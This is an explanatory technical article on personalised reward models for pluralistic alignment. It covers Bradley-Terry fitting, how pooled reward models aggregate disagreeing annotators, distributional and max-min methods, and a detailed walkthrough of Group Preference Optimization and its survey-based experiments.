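# Personalised reward models for pluralistic alignment: how GPO, VPL and PAL learn a user's preferences from a few examples

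## Reward models and what it means to personalise one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people will prefer that response. AI developers train reward models on human judgements, then use the scores to change how a language model answers or what an image generator draws. They usually train one shared reward model for everybody, pooling the judgements of all the people they asked and giving the model no information about who is judging. A personalised reward model also takes in information about a user or group, so it can score the same response high for one person and low for another.

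Three methods published between 2023 and 2025 personalise a reward model's score using a small set of judgements the user has already made. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced GPO and tested it mainly on the opinions of demographic groups and countries. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPL, which focuses on individual users. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework of the same name, short for pluralistic alignment, and a later paper, also titled *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), revised it.

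### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that people are asked for comparisons because they recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can spell out rules for it.

A comparison records only which response won, whereas the reward model has to produce a number. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, which goes back to a paper of 1952 by Bradley and Terry, connects the two. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the gap between their rewards:

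P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose somebody asks an assistant how to descale a kettle. Response A takes three sentences and response B fills a page, and the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula therefore allows for some inconsistency in people's choices, mostly when the two scores are close.

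Developers find the scores by maximum likelihood, which means they look for the parameter values that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise a loss. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the kettle example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picked A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picked B. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps over many comparisons to reduce the average loss. If 75 people in 100 pick A and nothing else constrains the two scores, the gap between them settles at ln 3, about 1.1, because that gap gives A a probability of 75%.

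Comparisons determine only the gap between scores, so scores of 12 and 11 for the kettle answers would predict the same 73%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, makes the general point that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. This is harmless with a single reward model, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any ranking. It becomes a problem when each user has a separate reward function, because the sizes of different users' scores are then not directly comparable. Poddar and colleagues ran into this and had to rescale the rewards before training on them.

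The most common kind of reward model is a language model with one small layer added on top. The language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the added layer turns the embedding into the score. Texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, so a model that has learned from one set of responses can score others that no person has judged. GPO, VPL and PAL all start from embeddings that an existing model supplies, so the new, preference-specific part can be small and doesn't have to process long passages of raw text.

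### What developers do with the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of a reward model. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being adjusted is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are the words of the response.

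The last step includes a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal case, according to Halpern and colleagues, the final probability of a response is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. If two responses start out equally likely and differ in reward by 1, the better one ends up with 73% of their combined probability when β is 1, and over 99% when β is 5. A modest error in the reward can become a large error in behaviour, which is one reason to care about whose judgements went into the score. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, have it write several responses, and use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring one.

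RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining on internet text. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, makes up a growing share. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people are likely to differ on these, so RLHF's narrower role does little to weaken the case for personalising it.

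### Whose preferences?

A shared reward model treats evaluators as interchangeable. If two of them disagree about the kettle answers, the BTL model treats the disagreement as noise around one common score. The gap of 1.1 in the kettle example is the same whether everyone leans towards A or a quarter of them firmly want B. Halpern and colleagues accept that this approach has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Where they don't, fitting the reward combines conflicting judgements into one collective preference, much as a voting rule does, and the training procedure determines the trade-off without anyone having to state it.

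The VPL and PAL papers both open with the question of whose preferences a system should follow. In the VPL paper, Poddar and colleagues answer that current practice relies on values chosen by a small set of AI researchers and assumes that all end users share them. This selection can begin before any model exists, when researchers choose whose judgements to collect. Chen and colleagues note in the PAL preprint that the researchers behind a widely used dataset of judgements on text summaries kept only labellers who agreed with them often enough. A reward model fitted to such data has little disagreement to learn from, whatever its design.

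*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) defines pluralistic alignment as treating human disagreement as part of the target rather than as noise to average away. Following earlier work, it separates three aims, which it illustrates with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An "Overton" system sets out the range of positions that people hold. A steerable system faithfully follows a stated condition, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first. A distributional system gives each answer as often as the population would, so if half the residents want a broad expansion, half of its answers support one.

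Personalisation overlaps with these aims but is not the same as any of them. Wu and Bodhwani class it as a neighbouring problem because accurately predicting one user's preferences does not establish that a system represents disagreement in the wider population. GPO comes close to the distributional aim in its main tests, where it predicts what share of a demographic group or a country gives each answer to a survey question, although Zhao and colleagues let "group" mean any collection of agents, down to a single person. VPL and PAL predict which of two responses a given user will choose. Success at that shows that a system can serve different people differently, but not that any user will encounter views other than their own.

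### The plan that the three methods share

Each method splits the reward model in two. Most of the parameters are common to all users, and training fits them to everyone's data. A small remaining part differs from user to user. The third ingredient is a procedure that works out the user-specific part from a few judgements, the context examples. For VPL and PAL the BTL formula needs only one addition, a term u for the user:

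P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, u) − r(B, u))))

Dividing a reward model into a shared part and a user-specific part assumes that people differ in a limited number of ways. What makes one answer longer or more formal than another is the same for every reader, so the model can learn it from everyone's judgements together. For a new user, it only has to learn how that person weighs such features. In PAL with two prototypes (learned reference users that the method blends to describe each person), the weights on the two must add up to one, so a single free number describes a user. A few comparisons can determine that number, but not the millions of parameters in a whole reward model.

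| | GPO | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and publication | Zhao and colleagues; preprint October 2023, ICLR 2024 | Poddar and colleagues; preprint August 2024, NeurIPS 2024 | Chen and colleagues; preprint June 2024, ICLR 2025 |
| Shared by all users | A transformer that predicts preference scores | An encoder and a reward model | A mapping of responses into a common space, and K prototypes |
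| User-specific part | The context examples themselves | A short vector z that stands for the user's tastes | K weights, one for each prototype |
| How the method infers it | The transformer reads the examples together with the new responses | The encoder turns the examples into a probability distribution over z | A brief fit of the weights, with everything else held fixed |

(ICLR and NeurIPS are two of the main machine-learning conferences, and a transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models.)

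GPO follows the plan least closely. It keeps no separate description of the user, and in its main experiments it predicts a preference score for each answer directly instead of deriving choices from a gap between rewards. Poddar and colleagues distinguish VPL from GPO by noting that GPO learns preferences over discrete answers to a question, whereas VPL learns a BTL reward over long prompts and responses. Zhao and colleagues still intend the trained GPO module as a drop-in replacement for a reward model and, like one, it scores responses for a particular audience.

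Unlike ordinary RLHF, all three methods need every judgement in the training set to be labelled with the user or group that made it. Poddar and colleagues consider this a light requirement, since annotators usually answer in batches. But a dataset that has discarded these identities cannot be used for these methods, even if its annotators disagreed a great deal.

Researchers can test a method on seen or unseen users. A seen user's judgements were in the training data, and researchers check whether the model predicts that person's choices on new pairs. An unseen user arrives after training. Chen and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two groups, because a method can learn a good description of every seen user and still have no way to describe an unseen one. Users of a deployed product are normally unseen. GPO and VPL handle both groups the same way, by running a user's context examples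 through a trained network. PAL learns the weights of seen users during training, and must do a small new fit for each unseen user.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on how to divide a budget for human feedback, discusses the three methods together. It describes GPO as adapting to group preferences, PAL as adapting to individual users through personalised reward models, and VPL as adapting to a hidden preference that the system can uncover by asking questions.

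### Simpler ways to personalise

Splitting a model in this way requires extra components. There are at least three more direct ways to personalise a reward model, and Zhao and colleagues used a version of each as a baseline for GPO.

The most obvious way to personalise a reward model is to train a separate one for every user or group. Each user or group must then supply enough comparisons to train its own model, and Chen and colleagues point out that the resulting model does not carry over to others.

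Another approach is to state the user's demographics in the prompt, such as an age bracket, a country or a political leaning, and let the language model infer the rest. This needs no training or past judgements, but it is less accurate about individuals, because people who share a label can differ widely and the model may rely on a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani consider such labels most defensible for defining and checking a reference population, and a poor basis for assuming that a group has one standard view.

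The last option is to paste the user's past choices into the prompt as worked examples. This uses the same evidence as the three methods, but the examples take up space. Each may contain a long prompt and a long response, and the model has to process them all again with every request. Zhao and colleagues could fit only as many examples as the context windows of their 2023 models allowed, though current models accept far longer prompts. The GPO transformer is trained specifically to infer preferences from examples, on many groups, before it is used on a new one, whereas an ordinary language model is trained to continue text and any skill it has at inferring tastes is a by-product.

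## What a single shared reward model learns when people disagree

When people want different things from the same answer, the score a shared reward model learns depends on the mix of people who supplied the comparisons. In simple cases, the BTL formula gives that score exactly.

### Fitting one score to two groups

Suppose that 70% of users prefer detailed answers to brief ones, with a reward gap of +2, and the other 30% prefer brief answers just as strongly, with a gap of −2. By the BTL formula, members of the majority pick the detailed answer 88% of the time and members of the minority pick it 12% of the time. Pooling the comparisons mixes these rates in proportion to the size of each group:

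0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652

Without any information about who made each choice, the reward model can only fit this overall rate. If it assigns a gap of g, and σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) is the predicted chance of choosing the detailed answer, the average loss is

−0.652 ln σ(g) − 0.348 ln(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − 0.652, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.652. The fitted gap is therefore ln(0.652 / 0.348), or about 0.63. More comparisons from the same population would only make this estimate more precise.

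Because 0.63 is positive, the shared model always ranks "detailed" higher. This matches 65% of all choices but only 12% of the minority's. A model given each user's type matches 88% of choices in both groups, and the other 12% are the inconsistent choices that the BTL formula allows. If the population splits evenly, the pooled rate is 50% and the fitted gap is zero, so the shared model scores the two answers equally even though every user has a clear preference.

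The 70/30 population and a uniform one in which everyone mildly prefers detailed answers both produce a gap of 0.63, but repeated judgements from the same person can distinguish them. If each user chooses between a detailed and a brief answer on two prompts, the two choices favour the same style 79% of the time in the divided population and 55% in the uniform one. Halpern and colleagues survey a general version of this result, in which one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but two comparisons per annotator can under mild conditions.

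Policy training can then widen the majority's advantage. At a β of 5, a policy that starts by giving detailed and brief answers equally often ends up giving detailed ones 96% of the time. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing "preference collapse".

### Disagreement in real data

The 70/30 split is invented, but disputes over length are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. It counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In hand-checked samples of the diverging pairs, verbosity played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in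 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from taste or ambiguous prompts rather than from annotators missing mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then trained BTL reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. The models assigned similar reward gaps to diverging pairs and to pairs on which annotators agreed, even when the training data included every individual judgement. In the two-group calculation, by contrast, disagreement shrinks the gap. The results probably differ because a real reward model has to score pairs it has never seen, with no direct evidence of how divisive each one is.

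Developers often worsen the problem by keeping only the majority vote on each pair. If three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair in the 70/30 example, the majority favours the detailed answer 72% of the time, and the fitted gap rises from 0.63 to 0.95. Adding more annotators per pair widens the gap further, which makes the model more confident even though people's preferences haven't changed.

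### More than two responses

With more than two possible responses, the shared model has to combine many conflicting comparisons into one ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which ranking results. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the model's inputs, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following or the day of the week.

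Setting the slope of the BTL loss to zero gives one equation for each response a, with both sums running over all the other responses c:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c)

The right-hand side measures how often people prefer a to the alternatives. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so a response that wins more often must receive a higher score. Dividing the right-hand side by the number of alternatives gives the Borda count, a measure from a voting rule. BTL fitting therefore ranks responses by their Borda counts, whatever the hidden context is. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a separate adjustable score for each response.

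Suppose an assistant can answer the kettle question with a page, a paragraph or a sentence. Of its users, 55% prefer the page, then the paragraph, then the sentence. The other 45% prefer the paragraph, then the sentence, then the page. Each user's choices are perfectly consistent.

| Response | Share preferring it to the page | to the paragraph | to the sentence | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
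| Page | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Paragraph | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| Sentence | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

The paragraph ranks first, with a fitted score about 0.5 higher than the page's, although most users prefer the page. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a tendency to favour broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, which critics of the Borda rule see as a bias towards blandness. If the majority vote on each pair were taken before fitting, the page would rank first because it beats both other responses. This follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, so an apparently routine data-cleaning step can change which response ranks first.

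Removing the sentence from the comparison also changes the order of the page and the paragraph, because the page beats the paragraph by 55% to 45% and then gets the higher score. This sensitivity matters in practice because language models can produce many near-copies of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues report that adding such copies can change the scores of unrelated responses. One remedy they describe gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, although developers then have to decide what counts as close.

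A separate problem arises when the reward model can't score each response independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed embedding features can rank two responses in the opposite order from the one everyone prefers. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so improving the fit on other pairs can reverse this one. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

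### Strength of feeling

A shared reward model fitted to people's choices gives little weight to how strongly they feel. Suppose the minority in the 70/30 example has a reward gap of −6 instead of −2. Its members now almost always choose the brief answer, but the fitted gap falls only from 0.63 to 0.48, so the shared model still scores the detailed answer higher. The average of users' reward gaps is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so the brief answer has the higher average reward.

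Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an imagined college-admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The information is a small inconvenience to them and very valuable to the low-income minority, but a reward model trained on pooled comparisons learns to give lower scores to responses that mention the grants.

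Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that BTL fitting does rank responses by their average reward if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and has the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case does not meet this condition because one response matters far more to some users than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average-reward ranking from comparisons that omit the hidden context, so changing the loss cannot solve the problem in general.

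Giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, because the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence. Pooled preference training may also give annotators an incentive to misreport their views, a known weakness it inherits from the Borda count.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to detect hidden context. Instead of a single score, a DPL model predicts a range of scores for each response. In the mean-and-variance version, each response has an average score μ and a standard deviation s. If a person preferred A to B, the loss is

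−ln Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the logistic function used in BTL. A large standard deviation pulls the predicted choice rate towards 50%. A mediocre response should beat weak alternatives and lose to strong ones, whereas a divisive response should win a substantial share of comparisons against both. Comparisons with many different responses therefore let the model distinguish a low average score from a wide spread of scores. A second version of DPL replaces the normal distribution with probabilities over a fixed set of possible scores.

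The method measures how much hidden context a dataset contains. It calculates r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, and treats the rest as the effect of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 on the combined data without labels showing which criterion applied.

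They also used the spread to make reward models more cautious, by scoring each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution. This penalises responses that are helpful by one criterion and harmful by the other. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The version of DPL with fixed possible scores did so 32.1% of the time when it used average scores, but only 13.4% with the cautious rule. This version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Modelling the spread did not reduce harmful preferences by itself, so the improvement came from avoiding divisive responses.

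Zhang and colleagues found spread similarly useful for real disagreements between annotators. Their distributional reward models were better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, raising AUROC by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

DPL still cannot identify who holds which view. In the 70/30 example, it could learn that opinions of detailed answers vary widely, but its formula draws the scores of the two responses independently. It does not capture the fact that people who like one detailed answer tend to like the next, and it has no input for a user's earlier choices. Poddar and colleagues make this point when they introduce VPL, and include DPL among the baselines in their accuracy tests. Knowing that a question is divisive can help a developer decide to ask the user for clarification, but choosing the answer a particular user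 wants requires information about that user.

### The impossibility argument and the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the problem of averaging into what they call an impossibility result. They assume that the population consists of a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward function. The pooled choice rate is then the average of the groups' rates, weighted by size, as in the 70/30 example. The main step of their argument, applied to two groups, is that the pooled rate differs from each group's rate by the difference between the groups' rates multiplied by the share of people outside that group. In the example, the groups' rates differ by 0.76, so the pooled rate differs from the minority's by 0.7 × 0.76 = 0.53 and from the majority's by 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.23.

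Their first result translates this into a minimum distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of a group's own reward:

distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

In this formula, η is the group's share of the population, D is an upper limit on the size of the response features, and ε measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, ε is the difference between their preference distributions. A second result shows that the mismatch also affects the policy. Measured by the group's own reward function, a policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of one trained for that group alone, and the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The proof assumes the reward is linear in bounded features.

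"Impossibility" here means only that a single policy cannot match a tailor-made policy for every group. If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, no single policy can be best for both, however developers train it. Chakraborty and colleagues' proposed remedy is also a single policy, so it divides the shortfall differently between the groups but cannot remove it for all of them.

The method first sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best explains that person's choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the policy in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the policy to increase that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The objective is to maximise the minimum expected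 reward across groups, following an egalitarian principle from social choice theory.

In the 70/30 example, suppose each group's preferred answer has a reward of 2 and the other answer has a reward of 0. Ignoring the drift penalty, the max-min policy gives detailed answers half the time, so both groups receive an average reward of 1. Always giving detailed answers would leave the minority with 0 but raise the population average to 1.4. The max-min policy would be the same if the minority made up only 1% of users. The calculation also assumes that both groups' rewards are on the same scale, which comparisons alone cannot establish. A compromise answer with a reward of 1.5 for everyone would be better than either policy, and the max-min method helps most when such answers exist.

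In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

In a larger test, they used Tulu2-7B, a language model from 2023, and had GPT-4 simulate annotators with different tastes. The accuracy of a single reward model on the minority group fell as its share of the training data shrank:

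| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority | Accuracy on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage to the minority occurs by the time the ratio reaches 2:1, while the majority gains only a few points. On the same pair of groups, Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. Judged by the minority's tastes, the max-min policy won 60% of the time, and a single-reward policy trained on the 10:1 mixture won 45%. Judged by the majority's tastes, they won 57.5% and 55.1%. The test had only 50 prompts, so a win rate could easily shift by seven points by chance. The minority's gain is more convincing because gains of about 10 points appeared on both of the other pairs of groups. But all the groups were simulated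 and sharply defined, which makes them easier to find than groups of real users.

### The case for a shared reward model

A shared reward model can use everyone's judgements to estimate each parameter. An estimate of one person's choice rate from ten choices on similar pairs is typically off by 10 to 16 percentage points, while ten thousand pooled choices give the population's rate to within about half a point. The pooled estimate is therefore usually more accurate for anyone whose true rate is within 10 points of the average. In the 70/30 example, both groups are more than 10 points from the average, so a personal estimate would usually be more accurate even with only ten choices.

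*PrefMoE* (2026) reports the same pattern after comparing a reward model that has a single encoder with one that directs judgements to several specialised sub-networks. The difference in performance was negligible with ten annotators whose preferences were fairly similar, but substantial with 100 annotators. A shared model can also learn from a varied population without adapting to individuals. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which used real people as judges, personalised training had only a "surprisingly small" advantage over training on diverse pooled preferences.

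Another argument for aggregation is that some decisions need a collective answer. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse a request and how it should word a refusal. The wording can reasonably vary from user to user, but the decision whether to help with a dangerous request should not, because the consequences fall on other people and a fully personalised reward would let users who dislike refusals train them away. A public body that publishes one statement on behalf of a city also needs a collective answer.

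When one answer has to serve everybody, developers can still choose a better rule for combining preferences. Halpern and colleagues compare rules by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average reward and the average reward a policy delivers. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that people make BTL choices, which become more consistent as a parameter η grows. If the policy always gives the answer with the highest BTL score, its distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically with η. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do well in head-to-head comparisons against any rival policy, reduces distortion to about η/2 when η is large. No rule that uses one comparison per person can achieve lower distortion.

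Halpern and colleagues describe a range of options from a single policy for everyone to a separate policy for each user. In between, developers can train several policies for different parts of the population. The system can then show users a selection of answers, combine them into a consensus statement, or pick a policy at random for each response so that minority styles still appear. Full personalisation fits each user most closely, but it risks narrowing the information people see and reinforcing what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues point to calls to limit it.

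Aggregation and personalisation can also be combined. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a personalised reward model for each potential member of a "jury", then applies a stage of democratic filtering. The collective decision takes individual preferences as its input, so disagreement remains visible until the jury has to settle it.

*PEBS* (2026) observes that naive pooling fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person, and describes partial pooling as the classical statistical fix. Partial pooling starts each person's estimate at the population average and moves it only as far as that person's own data justify. Someone with two judgements stays close to the average, while someone with hundreds can end up far from it. GPO, VPL and PAL use neural networks to pursue the same compromise between the population average and individual data.

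## Group preference optimisation: reading a group's answers in context

GPO trains a small transformer on groups whose answers researchers already have. At each step, the transformer takes in some of a group's answers and predicts the rest, and training adjusts it to reduce its errors. It can then take a handful of answers from an unfamiliar group and predict the others with no further training. Researchers call this meta-learning because the model learns how to adapt to new cases instead of learning the solution to one case.

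### Turning a survey into training data

Zhao and colleagues built their training data from multiple-choice surveys. Each pairing of a question with one of its answer options gives one data point (x, y), where x is an embedding of the question and option together, and y is the share of the group that chose that option.

One multiple-choice question in the GPO tests asked Americans how worried they were about climate change, with four possible answers. Among Hindu respondents, 65.5% chose "very worried" and 25.8% chose "fairly worried", so the group's first two data points for this question have y values of 0.655 and 0.258. The four y values add up to one. Every other group has the same four embeddings but different y values.

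GPO takes its embeddings from an existing language model, which it does not train further. This model processes the question and option as a single text and produces a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). GPO averages these lists into one. Each text needs to be embedded only once, and each data point takes up one position in the GPO transformer's input, however long the text is.

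### One training step

Training repeats the following steps until the predictions stop improving:

1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Draw a number m, the size of the context.
3. Split the group's n data points at random into m context points and n − m targets, keeping all the options of a question on the same side.
4. Give the transformer the context points with their scores and the targets without theirs.
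5. Compare the predicted scores with the true ones, and adjust the transformer's parameters to reduce the error.

In the published algorithm, m can be anything from 1 to n − 1. In the experiments, Zhao and colleagues drew m from the range 10 to 100, which is closer to what happens when a new group has supplied only a few answers. Because the split is random, the transformer can't rely on particular questions always being in the context.

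The objective is to make the true target scores as probable as possible, on average over groups g and context sizes m:

L(θ) = E over g, m of [ Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, context) ], with i running from m + 1 to n

Here θ stands for the transformer's parameters, and "context" for the m embeddings with their scores. The sum relies on the assumption that the target scores are conditionally independent, meaning that once the context is known, one target's score carries no further information about another's. Without this assumption, the objective would need the joint probability of all the target scores.

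The assumption can't be strictly true. The shares for one question add up to one, so a high share for "very worried" forces the others down. GPO enforces this constraint afterwards with a softmax, which exponentiates the predictions for a question's options and divides each result by the sum of the results. Errors on different questions are also likely to be related. If the context makes a group look less liberal than it is, the predictions on climate, guns and taxes may all be wrong in the same direction.

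GPO takes its architecture from Nguyen and Grover's *Transformer Neural Processes* (2022). In the simplest version, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each target and treats the targets as independent. Nguyen and Grover warn that this assumption can be too strong. In their tests on predicting points along random curves, a version that modelled the dependencies between targets did better on all three types of curve. Zhao and colleagues tried such alternatives for GPO in preliminary experiments and noticed no improvement. Their evaluation scores each survey question separately, so modelling how errors on different questions are correlated does little to improve the score.

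### What the transformer can learn from other groups

Because the training groups answered the same surveys, the transformer can learn the typical answer to each question and which answers tend to occur together. Suppose the training groups that most support stricter gun laws also worry most about climate change. The transformer can then use a new group's answers on guns to move its prediction for climate questions away from the typical answer.

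This is a learned form of partial pooling. GPO learns from its training groups how far a prediction should move from the typical answer, with no explicit setting for it, so the number of training groups matters as much as the number of questions. Nguyen and Grover could generate unlimited random curves, whereas GPO's main experiments had 22 demographic groups or 14 countries and used only some of them for training.

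### Making the order of examples irrelevant

Word order matters in language, so most transformers add a position code to each token. A group's answers have no natural order. Fifteen examples can be arranged in over a trillion ways, and the prediction should be the same for all of them. Nguyen and Grover call this property context invariance. They also want target equivariance, which means that rearranging the targets only rearranges the predictions in the same way.

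Removing the position codes gets most of the way to context invariance, because of how a transformer combines information. At each layer, a token i computes a weighted sum over the tokens j that it can attend to:

outputᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

The vectors q, k and v are learned transformations of the tokens. The weight wᵢⱼ is large when qᵢ and kⱼ match well, so a target about climate policy can draw mainly on the most informative context examples. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so without position codes, shuffling the context leaves the output unchanged.

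Without the codes, the transformer could not match each score to its answer if x and y were separate tokens. GPO therefore joins each embedding and its score into a single token (x, y). Targets have the same format, with a zero in place of the unknown score.

The attention mask specifies which tokens each token can draw on. Context tokens attend to one another. Target tokens attend to the context but not to other targets, as the independence assumption requires. Most language models instead use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With a causal mask, the order of the examples would matter even without position codes, because the first example could not attend to the others while the last could attend to them all.

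The network is small, with six layers and four attention heads. The language models that supply its embeddings have 7 or 13 billion parameters, which stay fixed during training.

### The survey experiments

Zhao and colleagues took 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA, which draws on the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, along with the answers of 22 US groups defined by region, education, gender, ideology, income, party, race or religion. They also took 2,554 questions and the answers from 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The embeddings came from Alpaca-7B or the chat version of Llama 2 13B, both released in 2023. They trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest.

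For each test group, GPO and the competing methods that used examples had 15 context examples with Alpaca and 20 with Llama 2. Each example contains much more information than a pairwise comparison, because it records how a whole group of respondents split across the answers.

The alignment score measures how close the predicted shares are to the real ones. For OpinionQA, where the answers usually run along a scale, it is

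A = average over questions of [ 1 − WD(P₁, P₂) / (N − 1) ]

P₁ and P₂ are the predicted and actual distributions, and N is the number of options apart from refusing to answer. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving the whole group by one option counts as one unit. Dividing by N − 1 puts the score between 0 and 1.

On the climate question, 45.4% of college graduates were very worried, 24.9% fairly worried, 20.2% not too worried and 9.4% not at all worried. GPO predicted 44.7%, 36.7%, 12.6% and 6.0%. The distance between the two distributions is the sum of the differences between their running totals, starting from "very worried", after each of the first three options. Those differences are 0.007, 0.111 and 0.035, so the distance is 0.153 and the score is 1 − 0.153/3 = 0.95. Predicting 25% for every option would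 have scored 0.81, so a score that looks high may be little better than a guess.

The answer options in GlobalOpinionQA often have no order, so its score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the shares option by option. This measure penalises small errors more heavily. The prediction for college graduates would score only about 0.87 (with base-2 logarithms), so results on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

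GPO had the highest average score on both datasets. On OpinionQA, it beat the second-best method by an average of 7.1% over the two language models and three group splits. On GlobalOpinionQA, it beat the second-best method by an average of 8.4%.

In-context fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself to infer a group's views from examples in its prompt, came closest to matching GPO on OpinionQA. Like GPO, it uses meta-learning, but it adjusts a much larger model, and on GlobalOpinionQA it took about 4.7 times as long to train on the same type of graphics card. The next best trained method on OpinionQA was fine-tuning a separate language model on each test group's 15 or 20 examples. Training a separate reward model for each group did worse, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting.

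Pasting the examples into a language model's prompt, without further training, made its OpinionQA predictions worse than giving it no information about the group. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was too unlike the model's training text. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, which tested four language models, including the newer Llama-3-70B, on OpinionQA. Adding five worked examples to a prompt that already named the group gave worse results than the best prompt without examples, although they note that the required output format may have contributed.

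### A missing comparison with the pooled average

GPO's competitors included a separate "reward model" for each group, but no shared model fitted to the training groups' pooled answers. The experiments therefore show that GPO uses a few examples better than several other methods do, but not how much better it does than a model that ignores the differences between groups.

This gap matters because the data were split by group, not by question. When GPO predicts a test group's answer to a question about climate change, it has already trained on other groups' answers to the same question, so it could score well by repeating their average.

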